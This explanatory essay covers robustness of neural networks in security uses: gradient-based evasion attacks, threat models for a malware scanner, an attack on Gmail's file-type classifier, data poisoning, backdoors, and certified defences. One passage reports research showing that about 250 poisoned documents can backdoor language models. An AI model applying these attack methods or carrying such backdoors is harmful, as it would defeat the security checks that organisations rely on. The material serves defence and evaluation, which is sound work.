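# Robust training, inference and predictability of neural networks in national and industrial security

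## Neural networks in security decisions, and how they fail

A neural network is a computer program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Security organisations use neural networks where people cannot check everything themselves. Antivirus software sorts files into harmless and malicious, intrusion detection systems watch computer networks for signs of a break-in, X-ray scanners mark suspicious shapes in baggage, and border gates compare a traveller's face with the passport photograph. *Robust and Secure Machine Learning for Security and Defense-Relevant Systems (RSML)*, from Cyberagentur, the German government's agency for cybersecurity innovation, lists drone-based reconnaissance and tactical situational awareness among the growing uses. *Wie verlässlich ist generative KI im Sicherheitskontext?* (2026), from Fraunhofer IIS, describes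 related work on models that extract buildings and streets from aerial and satellite images.

Operators of plants and power grids use machine learning to detect anomalies. The detection systems in *Qualitätstests für Cyber Security-Systeme* (2026), a notice from the Austrian Institute of Technology, monitor data traffic, computer behaviour and the underlying physical process. Not all of this is in use yet. *KI soll Strom-, Gas- und Datennetze krisenfest machen*, in the Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger, describes a project, starting only in 2027, on anomalies across coupled power, gas and data networks.

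### What a network computes

An input reaches the network as a list of numbers. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 of them, one each for the red, green and blue in every pixel. Each layer of the network multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results and passes the sums through a simple non-linear function (the most popular one, ReLU, replaces negative sums by zero). The last layer produces one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the prediction. Practitioners call these raw scores logits. A formula named softmax turns them into positive numbers that add up to one:

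$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

Here $z_c$ is the score of class $c$. If "harmless", "suspicious" and "malicious" receive the scores 6, 1 and 0, softmax gives them probabilities of about 0.991, 0.007 and 0.002.

Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, which measures how bad an answer is. The loss is usually $-\ln p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the network assigns to the correct class $y$. In the example, the loss is 0.009 if the file is harmless and 6.0 if it is malicious. The gradient of the loss gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. Training software moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats the process with the next batch of examples.

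An attacker needs very little besides this. Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, write the two problems in the same notation. Training looks for weights $\theta$ that make the loss small:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \text{loss}(\theta, x, y)$$

The attack holds the weights fixed and looks for a change $\delta$ to the input that makes the same loss large:

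$$\max_{\delta \in \Delta}\ \text{loss}(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

The software that computes the gradient for the weights can also compute it for the input, with one entry per pixel value. The sign of each entry gives the direction in which to move that value, and its size measures how much harm a small move does. An attacker who wants one particular wrong answer instead raises the score of that class step by step until it is the highest. Lecture slides from the University of Oslo (2021) recommend using the logits for this rather than the softmax probabilities, because the softmax curve is almost flat when a probability is close to zero or one, so its gradient is too small to guide the search well.

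### How large a change counts as small

The symbol $\Delta$ above stands for the perturbation set, meaning all the altered versions of an input that the attacker may use. Without such a limit the problem is trivial, since an attacker could replace a picture of a rifle with a picture of a pig. Research on images mostly sets the limit with one of two measures:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \qquad\qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

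The ℓ∞ measure ("ell-infinity") is the largest change to any single value, and the ℓ2 measure is ordinary straight-line distance. Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 lets an attacker change all 150,528 values at once, each by up to 8 levels, or about 3% of the range. A value of 120 could become anything from 112 to 128. An ℓ2 limit of 0.5 (with the range scaled to run from 0 to 1) lets the attacker change one value by about 128 levels and leave the rest alone, or change every value by about a third of a level.

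Even the modest ℓ∞ limit leaves up to 17 choices for every value, and the number of permitted images has more than 185,000 digits. Nobody can try them all, so a tester has to search the set with an attack or prove properties of the whole set.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a model that only computes a weighted sum to show why such a small change can have a large effect. If there are $n$ inputs, the weights have average size $m$, and the attacker moves every input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum shifts by $\epsilon m n$. With 150,528 inputs, weights of size 0.01 and a limit of 8/255, the shift is about 47, which would swamp the scores in the example above. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel, typically shifting the sum by only $\epsilon m \sqrt{n}$, here about 0.12. A network can therefore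 handle random noise well and still fail when an attacker chooses a change no larger than that noise.

The same paper applied the idea to neural networks by moving every input value by $\epsilon$ in the direction of the gradient's sign, a one-step attack known as the fast gradient sign method. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, a network then misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. The change was large ($\epsilon = 0.25$, about eight times the 8/255 limit), but people could still read the digits, which are nearly pure black and white. Goodfellow and colleagues also showed an example in which a network misclassified a photograph after a change about as large as the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can store.

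They concluded that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like weighted sums. That explanation has not held up well. A ReLU network is made of many linear pieces joined together, and the explanation requires the original and altered images to lie on the same piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this and found the two images on different pieces, with more bends along the attack direction than along a random one. The arithmetic is exact for linear models but at best a partial explanation for deep ones. Mądry and colleagues give a simpler reason that does not depend on this dispute: ordinary training minimises the average loss on natural examples, and that objective does not take an adversary into account.

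### Manipulation, shift and confident error

Altering an input at the time of use is only one way to interfere. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, sort attacks by the stage at which the attacker gets access:

- **Evasion** means altering an input at the time of use to obtain a wrong output. The altered input is an adversarial example.
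- **Poisoning** means altering the training data to change what the network learns.
- A **backdoor** is a planted behaviour that appears only when an input contains a chosen trigger, such as a small pattern in the corner of an image. The attacker typically has to reach both the training data and the later input.

Real attacks on record are simpler than the gradient method suggests. Vassilev and colleagues recount that in the second half of 2020 the identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks with masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people. The figure does not measure how many succeeded. In a study of a commercial detector for phishing pages, researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without using optimisation. Researchers have also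 evaded commercial malware and email filters, but as demonstrations. For now, the gradient attack is a better model of the worst case than of the usual criminal, and it remains the right standard where the opponent may have time, money and a copy of the network.

A network can also fail without an attacker. Mądry and Kolter point out in *Adversarial Robustness* that performance is usually measured as the fraction of mistakes during testing, while the data encountered in use do not follow the distribution of the training data. This difference is called distribution shift, or drift when it develops over time. In AIT's power grid example, a thunderstorm pushes the readings away from normal, and the intrusion detection system raises an alarm although nobody has broken in. Such false alarms take up staff time because every alarm must be investigated immediately.

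The remaining failure is a confident error on an ordinary input. Softmax divides a total of one among the given classes, leaving no probability for "none of these". The 0.991 in the earlier example comes from the gaps between three scores, and the formula does not ensure that such answers are right 99 times in 100. Calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and how often the network is right, has to be measured separately. If an operator sends only low-confidence cases to a human reviewer, that review will never catch a confident error.

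### Clean, robust and certified accuracy

Because the failures differ, one accuracy figure cannot cover them. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated set of attacks. Certified accuracy is the share it classifies correctly with a proof that no input in the perturbation set changes the class. (For one method, randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes a vote, the proof holds only with a stated probability.)

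Suppose a network classifies 940 of 1,000 test images correctly, so its clean accuracy is 94%. An attack within the 8/255 limit changes the answer on 380 of these, which leaves 560 and a robust accuracy of 56%. A proof shows that no permitted change can alter the answer on 410 of those 560, so certified accuracy is 41%. The share of test images that would withstand every permitted change lies between 41% and 56%, because neither the attack nor the proof succeeded on the other 150.

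Robust accuracy is thus an upper estimate, which a better attack can lower. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) set up a public ranking of image networks under ℓ∞ and ℓ2 limits because evaluations so often overestimated robustness. It tests every model with the same combination of attacks, which had found failures that almost all of the original publications' own evaluations missed. All three figures also depend on the perturbation set, so robust accuracy under a limit of 8/255 does not measure robustness to an attacker who wears a wig.

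### What a test without failures proves

Testers often look for failures so rare that the test contains none. Elementary probability gives the most they can then claim. If the true failure rate is $p$ and the trials are independent, the chance of $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance drops to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

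The approximation works because $\ln 0.05$ is about $-3.0$ and $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. If a file scanner at an electricity company passes 3,000 randomly drawn harmless files without a false alarm, the upper bound on its false alarm rate is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. If the true rate were higher, the chance of seeing no false alarms in 3,000 files would be less than 5%. To support a claim of fewer than one failure in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. A single failure in n trials raises the bound from 3/n to roughly 4.7/n.

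The rule assumes two conditions that security work often breaks. Trials must be independent, so a thousand X-ray images of one suitcase are much closer to one trial than to a thousand. Trials must also come from the same source as the cases met in use, but an attacker does not draw inputs at random. Random noise rarely causes a wrong answer, as Mądry and colleagues illustrate, while changes in the gradient direction often do. A failure rate of one in a million under random sampling therefore gives no assurance against an attacker who can compute the failing input.

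### What public bodies ask for

Governments that fund this research want stronger assurance than a good test record. Germany's Cyberagentur, founded in 2020 under the joint leadership of the defence and interior ministries, opened its competition *Robust and Secure Machine Learning (RSML)* in March 2023. The programme calls for components whose outputs stay within defined limits even under adverse and potentially hostile conditions, such as poor visibility or a lost connection. Its five research areas are automated data quality assurance, formal verification of models, secure embedding in larger systems, hybrids of neural and symbolic methods, and verification over the whole life cycle. The tender also covers whether and how far security can be demonstrated, and where the limits of verifiability lie. The work ranges from basic research to laboratory prototypes.

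Cyberagentur's *Focus* reports that five teams advanced in the competition from eleven short concepts, after an evaluation involving the armed forces and the federal office for information security (BSI). Cyberagentur set aside €25 million for phases 2 to 5. Three consortia spent the year to November 2025 on securing training data, and according to Cyberagentur's *AI training under fire* (2026), the same number are now working on the training process itself. The European Union is also seeking models that withstand poisoning, backdoors and misclassification, through a 2026 research call summarised by Germany's coordination centre for cybersecurity, NKCS (2025).

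The agency admits it is unclear whether anyone can deliver this. At the launch, the project's head, Daniel Gille, said that maximum safety in these uses "cannot be guaranteed at the moment" (Cyberagentur, 2023). The programme page adds that formal proofs of how models behave are missing or insufficient, and that it is uncertain to what extent the aims can be achieved at all. A funder has some interest in stressing how hard its problem is, but NIST's assessment is similar. Vassilev and colleagues write that the widely used learning algorithms have no security proofs of the kind that support much of modern cryptography, and that many defences are in use because they appear to work in practice.

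## Specifying the decision, the attacker and the tolerable error

A tester can check whether a network is secure only after learning which decision it supports, who may interfere with it and how many errors the organisation can accept. The organisation should write these down before anyone trains the network.

In an invented example, an electricity company's file scanner checks 100,000 files a day, mostly email attachments and downloads, and 100 of them are malicious. It flags 99% of the malicious files and 1% of the harmless ones.

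### Why most alarms are false

The scanner catches 99 of the 100 malicious files. It also flags 1% of the 99,900 harmless files, which makes 999 false alarms. Only 99 of the day's 1,098 alarms are true, so its precision (the share of alarms that are true) is about 9%.

The reason is the base rate, the share of all files that are malicious. If $\pi$ is the base rate, $t$ the share of malicious files flagged and $f$ the share of harmless files flagged, Bayes' theorem gives

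$$P(\text{malicious} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}$$

With $\pi$ at 0.1%, precision depends mainly on the false-alarm rate $f$. Catching every malicious file would raise precision only from 9.0% to 9.1%. For half the alarms to be true, false alarms would have to fall to 99 a day, a rate of 99/99,900 or about 0.1%, which is a tenth of the present rate.

This is easy to miss in an ordinary test. On a test set with 1,000 malicious and 1,000 harmless files, the same scanner would raise 990 true alarms and 10 false ones, for a precision of 99%. Accuracy is also misleading, because a scanner that never raised an alarm would be right on 99.9% of the company's files, while this one would be right on 99.0%.

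Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made the base-rate argument about systems that search computer logs for break-ins. He assumed a small installation with 1,000,000 log entries a day and two attempted intrusions, each of which leaves traces in ten entries. Even a detector that catches every intrusion needs a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be true. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% are true. Axelsson had no experiments on security staff, but studies of plant control rooms suggested to him that most operators would stop trusting a device by the time half its alarms were false.

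### Setting the threshold from costs

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that acting on every alarm is expensive, but ignoring alarms makes a detector useless. A company can decide which alarms to act on by assigning a monetary cost to each type of error.

Here a false positive is a false alarm, with cost $C_{FP}$, and a false negative is a missed malicious file, with cost $C_{FN}$. Doran, in *Security and Safety Aspects of AI in Industry Applications*, uses "false positive" for a faulty product that passes as good, the kind of error a malware analyst would call a false negative.

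Suppose the scanner gives a file probability $p$ of being malicious. Flagging it costs $(1-p)\,C_{FP}$ on average, because the alarm is false with probability $1-p$. Letting it through costs $p\,C_{FN}$ on average. Flagging is cheaper when

$$p\,C_{FN} > (1-p)\,C_{FP} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP}+C_{FN}}$$

If a miss does 500 times as much harm as a false alarm, the threshold for raising an alarm is a probability of 1/501, or about 0.2%. A two-class network that picks the class with the higher score uses a threshold of 50%, which is right only if both errors are equally harmful.

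At these prices, a precision of 9% is a good bargain. Counting one false alarm as one unit, the scanner's errors cost 999 + 500 = 1,499 units a day, while having no scanner would cost 50,000. Cutting false alarms from 999 to 99 saves 900 units, which pays for only 1.8 more missed files a day. So the stricter setting is worth having only if the scanner still catches at least 97.2% of malicious files. (This treats every false alarm as equally expensive, which stops being true once there are more alarms than staff can review.)

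The formula also needs a probability that fits the company's own traffic. Suppose the developers trained the scanner on equal numbers of malicious and harmless files. Its probabilities are then based on prior odds of 1 to 1 that a file is malicious, when the real odds are 1 to 999. To correct this, the operator converts each probability into odds and divides by 999. A stated 50% becomes 0.1%, which is below the threshold, and a file needs a stated probability of 67% before it is worth flagging. Without the correction, the company would flag every file with a stated probability above 0.2% and get more alarms than it could handle.

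Even a well-corrected probability is reliable only for files like those the scanner has processed before. An attacker can edit a file to lower $p$ below any threshold, so the specification has to cover the attacker too.

### Writing a threat model

A threat model describes what the attacker wants, knows and can change. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) write that threat models usually cover the attacker's goal, knowledge, capabilities and strategy, and argue that each of these should cover the whole system around the network.

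The attacker's goal here is to get a working malicious file to an employee, either by fooling the network or perhaps by sending a password-protected archive that the scanner cannot open. Apruzzese and colleagues give the example of Facebook's spam defences, which look for automated behaviour, fake or stolen accounts and unusual activity before any network classifies the content of a post. A spammer has to get past every layer, and usually cannot tell which one stopped a failed attempt.

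Descriptions of the attacker's knowledge are often vague. Researchers say "white-box" for an attacker who knows everything about a model and "black-box" for one who knows nothing, but Apruzzese and colleagues found that some papers include the training data in "white-box" and others leave it out. They recommend stating whether the attacker has perfect, limited or zero knowledge of each component. *Mitigating Adversarial Gray-Box Attacks Against Phishing Detectors* (2022) argues that real attackers mostly fall between the extremes. Perfect knowledge does occur, though. Gmail ran Magika, Google's network for identifying file types, with the same weights that anyone could download until researchers reported the problem.

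An attacker without a copy of the model can still submit files and see the results, so the threat model needs to limit the number of queries and specify what the attacker sees in response. In a 2021 competition that Apruzzese and colleagues analysed, contestants had to alter ten phishing pages until seven detectors passed them all. Four teams succeeded, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. Query counts are a poor measure of effort, because the winning pair made their last submission on day 42, while a single contestant had finished on day 12 with 608 queries. The contestants also saw each detector's probability, which is far more useful to an attacker than just being told "blocked". *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* found that query attacks on commercial cloud services work less well than suggested by published success rates, which exceed 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries.

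The specification should list the attacker's access to the training data separately, because a scanner trained on public malware collections may have learned partly from files that attackers put there.

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) explains that the order of moves also matters. If attackers have to commit to a method first, the defender can collect samples and train on them. But a fixed scanner that the defender installs first has to withstand whatever attackers invent afterwards. The electricity company should assume that attackers move second.

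### Which changes leave the attack working

Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers by what they have to preserve when they prepare an input:

| Constraint on the input | Example |
|---|---|
| People must be unable to tell it from the original | Gilmer and colleagues found no compelling case |
| It must keep the content of a given original | A pirated boxing match that viewers can still enjoy |
| It must look like a genuine input | A disguised face that passes both a camera and a guard |
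| It must carry a certain content or function | Spam that still advertises, malware that still runs |
| None | Unlocking a stolen phone by any means |

Digital images suit the pixel limits described earlier because any set of allowed pixel values is still an image. A program is much less forgiving, since one wrong byte can stop it from running. On the other hand, nobody has to find the altered program similar to the original. The two perturbation sets look quite different:

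$$\Delta_{\text{image}}(x) = \{x' : \|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon\}$$

$$\Delta_{\text{program}}(x) = \{x' : x' \text{ runs and does the same harm as } x\}$$

Software can check the image condition instantly. For a program, somebody has to run the altered file on an isolated machine.

*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this constraint hinders an attacker. The researchers attacked Magika, which Gmail uses to send each attachment to a scanner for its file type. Magika reads only 1,536 bytes from the start, middle and end of a file. The researchers used the gradient to find the bytes that most affected the classification, tried replacements and kept the one that degraded it most. When they ignored whether the files still worked, changing 5 bytes was enough to make Magika misclassify 90% of files from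 113 types.

They then restricted the changes to places that the format ignores, such as comments in a PDF or file names inside a ZIP archive. Across seven common formats, they reached 90% with 13 bytes and 100% with more. Keeping the file working therefore made the attack only slightly harder. Most common binary formats have room for more than 1,000 such bytes near the start.

Nasr and colleagues use the number of changed bytes to compare how difficult attacks are and how much a defence helps. They do not present it as a real limit on attackers. Malware authors already encrypt and repackage their programs, which changes nearly everything in the file while the harm stays the same.

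Chen, Liao and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties*, suggest asking what each change costs the attacker. One of their requirements is monotonicity, which means that increasing a certain feature can never make an input look less suspicious. If a malware detector has this property for the features that added content affects, padding a malicious file with harmless material cannot make it look less suspicious. Another requirement covers features that attackers can change at almost no cost. Once the classifier is highly confident that an input is malicious, no change to those features may make it classify the input as harmless. Chen and colleagues trained a detector of Twitter spam accounts, built from logical rules rather than a neural network, to satisfy five such properties. This lowered its detection rate by 5.4% and raised its false-alarm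 rate by 0.1%. At the electricity company, an extra 0.1 percentage points would mean another 100 false alarms a day, so even a small increase needs checking against the base rate.

An attacker who alters a physical object cannot set pixel values directly, because a camera produces the image. In conference slides on road signs, Hammel lists camera noise, viewing angle, lighting and background as conditions that can spoil a pixel-level attack. Noise affects larger stickers less, and an attacker is often free to use them. Gilmer and colleagues expect an impostor at a guarded gate to prefer a good prosthetic disguise, which also fools the guard, to glasses that fool only the software. A threat model for a camera should therefore state the distances, angles and lighting it covers, what people may wear or attach to objects, and whether anyone is watching.

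### Do small-change tests matter for security?

Much of the research on robust networks tests them against norm-bounded changes, whose size stays under a small limit such as 8/255. Researchers have debated since at least 2018 whether this work makes any real system safer.

Gilmer and colleagues (2018) counted well over fifty defence papers that appeared to follow the same rules, under which the attacker receives a random test example and may change it only slightly. They could not find a product whose attackers would have to follow those rules. For example, somebody who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign with a bag or knock it down. The norms used to measure the size of a change are also a poor guide to what people notice, since shifting a picture by one pixel is barely visible but usually counts as a large change. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*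 (2020) still found it unclear how the standard threat model applied to deployed systems.

Apruzzese and colleagues found that, of 88 papers on attacks and defences at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, 63% ran their experiments on images and only 5% considered malware, phishing or intrusion detection. They also quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, who said that optimising an adversarial example costs criminals little, and that the expensive part is building a tool that produces varied attacks without a recognisable signature.

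The phishing study mentioned earlier, also by Apruzzese and colleagues, is good evidence that simple methods work. It is weaker evidence that nobody uses gradients. It covered only pages the detector was uncertain about, so it would have missed a fully successful attack, which would make the detector classify the page as harmless with high confidence. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot be sure how the attackers made the pages. A search of the AI Incident Database, which then held over 1,600 reports, returned two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning", but victims cannot report evasions they did not notice.

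Specialists in network intrusion detection make the same case. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) argues that attackers can rarely use these methods in practice, and *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) states that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade such a system. Outsiders normally cannot see or query the model, and the features of network traffic are too interdependent to change freely. Both papers cite Apruzzese and colleagues for the lack of evidence, so they should not count as independent confirmation.

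Nasr and colleagues give the most concrete reply. They agree that there are very few known cases of real attackers using gradients, and that simpler methods are usually easier. But they argue that the gradient attack was easier in Gmail, because hiding malicious behaviour from a specialised scanner takes a lot of work, while changing a few bytes could send the file to the wrong scanner. With Google's permission, they sent a malicious PDF to their own account, and Gmail delivered it. This is a proof of concept, since they had to remove the ".pdf" ending, which might put off some recipients, and pick a sample that popular antivirus products did not detect. Google still deployed a defended version in response. Against this version, attackers using substitute models they had trained succeeded only 20% of the time with 50 changed bytes.

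The electricity company should test inexpensive attacks first and then more expensive ones, because a group that wants to interrupt a power supply may be willing to spend much more than a phisher. Tests that make small changes to an input are still useful for finding weaknesses. However, a real attacker could also make other changes to a digital image, so passing such a test is only weak evidence that a model is secure. For files, a failure counts only if the altered file still works.

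### A specification for the scanner

The company can now put its requirements on one page. Its managers have to defend the limits they chose for attackers. Three of the four successful teams in the phishing competition would have fallen within the limit of 1,000 queries, and the 50-byte limit allows a comparison with the Gmail results. If attackers altered all 100 malicious files in a day, a detection rate of 90% would let ten through.

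The pass marks for ordinary files are stricter than the rates they support, because a scanner can do well on a sample by luck. A scanner that really misses 1% of malicious files would miss four or fewer out of 1,000 only about 3% of the time.

| Item | Requirement | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Hold a file for review if its probability of being malicious, corrected for the base rate, exceeds 1/501; otherwise deliver it | Compare logged probabilities with logged decisions |
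| Traffic | 100,000 files a day, about 100 of them malicious | Review held files and a random sample of delivered ones every month |
| False alarms | At most 1% of harmless files; long-term aim 0.1%, with at least 97.2% of malicious files caught | At most 80 alarms on 10,000 harmless files from the company's own traffic, none used in training |
| Misses | At most 1% of malicious files | At most 4 misses on 1,000 recent, unrelated malicious files, none used in training |
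| Attacker's goal | Deliver a working malicious file without an alarm | Count an attack as successful only if the file still does its harm |
| Attacker's knowledge | Zero in one test; a complete copy of the scanner in another | Report the two results separately |
| Queries | 1,000 without a copy, answered only by "held" or "delivered"; unlimited with a copy | Log every query during the test |
| Training data | Attackers may supply up to 0.1% of training files through public collections, but cannot alter the company's own files or labels | Trace the origin of every training file; train on a set with planted files |
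| Permitted changes | Any change that leaves the file working and equally harmful | Run altered files on an isolated machine |
| Result under attack | At least 90% of malicious files still held after changes of up to 50 bytes; report the rate for larger changes | Try simple tricks first, then gradient attacks |
| Added content | Appending harmless material never lowers the probability of being malicious | Prove it for all files, or search for a counterexample |
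| Retesting | After every retraining, or if the base rate doubles or halves | Compare with the monthly traffic review |

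## Choosing and protecting the training data

The electricity company's specification sets pass marks for its scanner, but a scanner can meet them on one collection of files and fail on another. The company has to decide which files to use for training and which to keep for testing, and stop attackers from adding their own.

### How test results become too good

*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp et al., 2020) examines 30 papers from ten years of leading security conferences and finds that mistakes in design and evaluation were widespread. Its experiments show that individual mistakes can produce unrealistic performance figures.

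Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, looked closely at the detection of malicious Android apps. Published F1 scores of up to 0.99 seemed to leave little room for improvement. The F1 score combines precision with the share of malicious files caught:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

Here $TP$ is the number of malicious files caught, $FP$ the number of false alarms and $FN$ the number of misses. The company's scanner scores 0.99 on a test set with equal numbers of malicious and harmless files, but only 198/1,198, or 0.17, on a day of real traffic. The mix of files in the experiment differs from the mix in use, which Pendlebury and colleagues call spatial bias.

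They also found temporal bias, which comes from ignoring dates. Researchers often shuffle all their files and put, say, 80% of them into the training set. Suppose a new family of malware appears in June and the collection contains 50 variants of it. About 40 end up in the training set, so the scanner easily recognises the other ten. When the family first appeared, the scanner would have had no examples to learn from. A fair test uses files from before a certain date for training and only later files for testing.

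Pendlebury and colleagues used their rules to evaluate three Android classifiers on 129,000 apps spanning three years, and argue that published results are commonly inflated. An extended version of the study, *TESSERACT* (2024), found that classifiers may perform inconsistently over time even with retraining. The company should therefore repeat the test on later files over several periods rather than rely on one good result.

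A network can also learn to recognise where a file came from. If all the malicious files come from a public collection and all the harmless ones from the company's mailboxes, the network may learn to recognise the company's letterhead. It would then do well on a test set built the same way but flag harmless invoices from new suppliers. The company can check for this by testing the scanner on malicious files from its own mailboxes and harmless files from elsewhere.

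Duplicates cause a similar problem, because attackers send out many slightly different copies of the same file. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 malicious test files are near-copies of training files, and the scanner catches all of those but misses 4% of the 100 new ones. It then misses only about four files in 1,000, so it may well pass a specification that allows a 1% miss rate, even though its miss rate on new files is too high.

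Labels are often uncertain too. If 50 of the 10,000 "harmless" test files are really malicious, a good scanner will flag them and use up 50 of its 80 permitted alarms. Removing every file that experts disagree about would make the labels more reliable, but it would also make the test too easy by removing the difficult cases.

### Poisoning and backdoors

An attacker can introduce errors like these deliberately. In ordinary poisoning, the attacker might add malicious files labelled "harmless" to a public collection, so that the scanner learns to pass similar files. To plant a backdoor, the attacker adds the same rare marker to many files labelled "harmless". The scanner learns that the marker means "harmless", and the attacker later puts the marker into a malicious file. Ordinary files hardly ever contain the marker, so clean accuracy stays the same and a normal test does not reveal the backdoor.

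Some backdoor triggers occur naturally. *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders*, from IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, describes a network that distinguishes soldiers from civilians by their fatigues. A backdoor could make it classify anyone wearing a military patch as a civilian.

Looking through the training examples is not a reliable defence against poisoning. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of IARPA's TrojAI programme, describes "clean-label" attacks on image classifiers in which no single training example looks suspicious. *Robustness and Vulnerability Measurement of Deep Learning Methods for Cyber Defense* (Martinsen, Kang and colleagues, 2022) mentions a defence that discards training examples if they reduce the model's performance. This may work against crude poisoning, but the examples that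 plant a backdoor need not reduce performance on ordinary inputs.

### How many poisoned examples are enough

A team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested whether the success of a poisoning attack depends on the percentage of the training data that the attacker controls. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker controlled a certain percentage. This made large language models look fairly safe, since even 0.1% of their training text is an enormous amount to write.

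*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks on language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, trained from scratch. Larger models were trained on more text, with training sets ranging from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words), but about 250 poisoned documents were enough for the attack to succeed at every size. The share of poisoned text that an attacker needed therefore fell sharply as the models grew. Smaller experiments varied the ratio of poisoned to clean data and when the poisoned documents appeared in training. The researchers saw the same pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model.

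Even the 13-billion-parameter model is small compared with today's leading systems, so applying the result to those systems is an extrapolation. A backdoor also has to survive the later training meant to make a model helpful and safe. Reese and colleagues summarise an earlier experiment in which researchers poisoned 0.1% of the initial training data with four kinds of attack. Three had measurable effects after the later training, while attacks meant to make the model ignore its safety rules were less persistent.

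The figure of 250 does not apply to a file scanner, which is a different kind of network, but the company should still express its poisoning limit as a number of files as well as a percentage. If it trains on a million files, its limit of 0.1% means 1,000 planted files. Doubling the training data would halve their share but might not weaken a backdoor. The company can test this by planting 1,000 files with its own marker and measuring how often the scanner then passes malware containing it.

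### A defence with a proof

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, developed a method that can prove that a limited number of planted samples cannot change a prediction. The company would divide its training files into $k$ parts, train a separate classifier on each part and let the classifiers vote. A hash function, which turns the contents of a file into a number, determines the part that each file goes into. Since this depends only on the file itself, adding one file never moves another. One inserted or removed file therefore affects only one classifier and changes at most one vote. (Training also has to be repeatable, so that the same part always produces the same classifier.)

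Suppose 240 classifiers vote on a file, with 140 votes for "malicious" and 100 for "harmless". Each vote that the attacker switches reduces the lead of 40 by two. After 19 planted files, the result is at worst 121 to 119. After 20 it could be 120 to 120, so the outcome depends on how the company breaks ties. The number of inserted or removed files that the result can withstand is

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{n_1 - n_2 - t}{2} \right\rfloor$$

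where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the votes for the winner and the runner-up, the brackets mean rounding down, and $t$ is 0 if the winner would also win a tie and 1 if it would not. In the construction in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), the class with the smaller index wins ties. If the company lists "malicious" first, the result withstands 20 planted files. If it lists "harmless" first, the result withstands 19. Altering an existing file counts as removing one and inserting another, so the guarantee covers ten altered files in the first case and nine in the second.

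The disadvantage is that each classifier learns from only a small part of the data. Even a unanimous vote of $k$ classifiers can withstand at most $k/2$ planted files. To withstand 1,000 planted files in a million, the company would need at least 2,000 classifiers, each trained on about 500 files. Collecting more data would not help if attackers still supplied 0.1% of it. With $N$ training files, each classifier would get at most

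$$\frac{N}{k} \le \frac{N}{2 \times 0.001\,N} = 500$$

files on average. A classifier that has seen only 500 files would probably miss far more than 1% of new malware, and a vote among such classifiers may not make up for it.

How much accuracy this costs depends on the task. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, Levine and Feizi certified at least half of the test images against more than 500 inserted images. This requires over 1,000 classifiers, so each learned from fewer than 60 of the 60,000 training images on average. Digits are simple enough for that to work. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, they could certify half of the test images against only nine insertions among 50,000 training images. Ordinary networks classify well over 90% of these photographs correctly, though without any guarantee against poisoning. (The vote's clean accuracy is higher than these certified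 figures.)

This drawback may be hard to avoid. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* argues that partition aggregation is within a constant factor of the best possible defence if the conjecture is true and the classifiers learn as much as possible from few examples. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) describes a version with stronger guarantees, in which several classifiers share each training sample.

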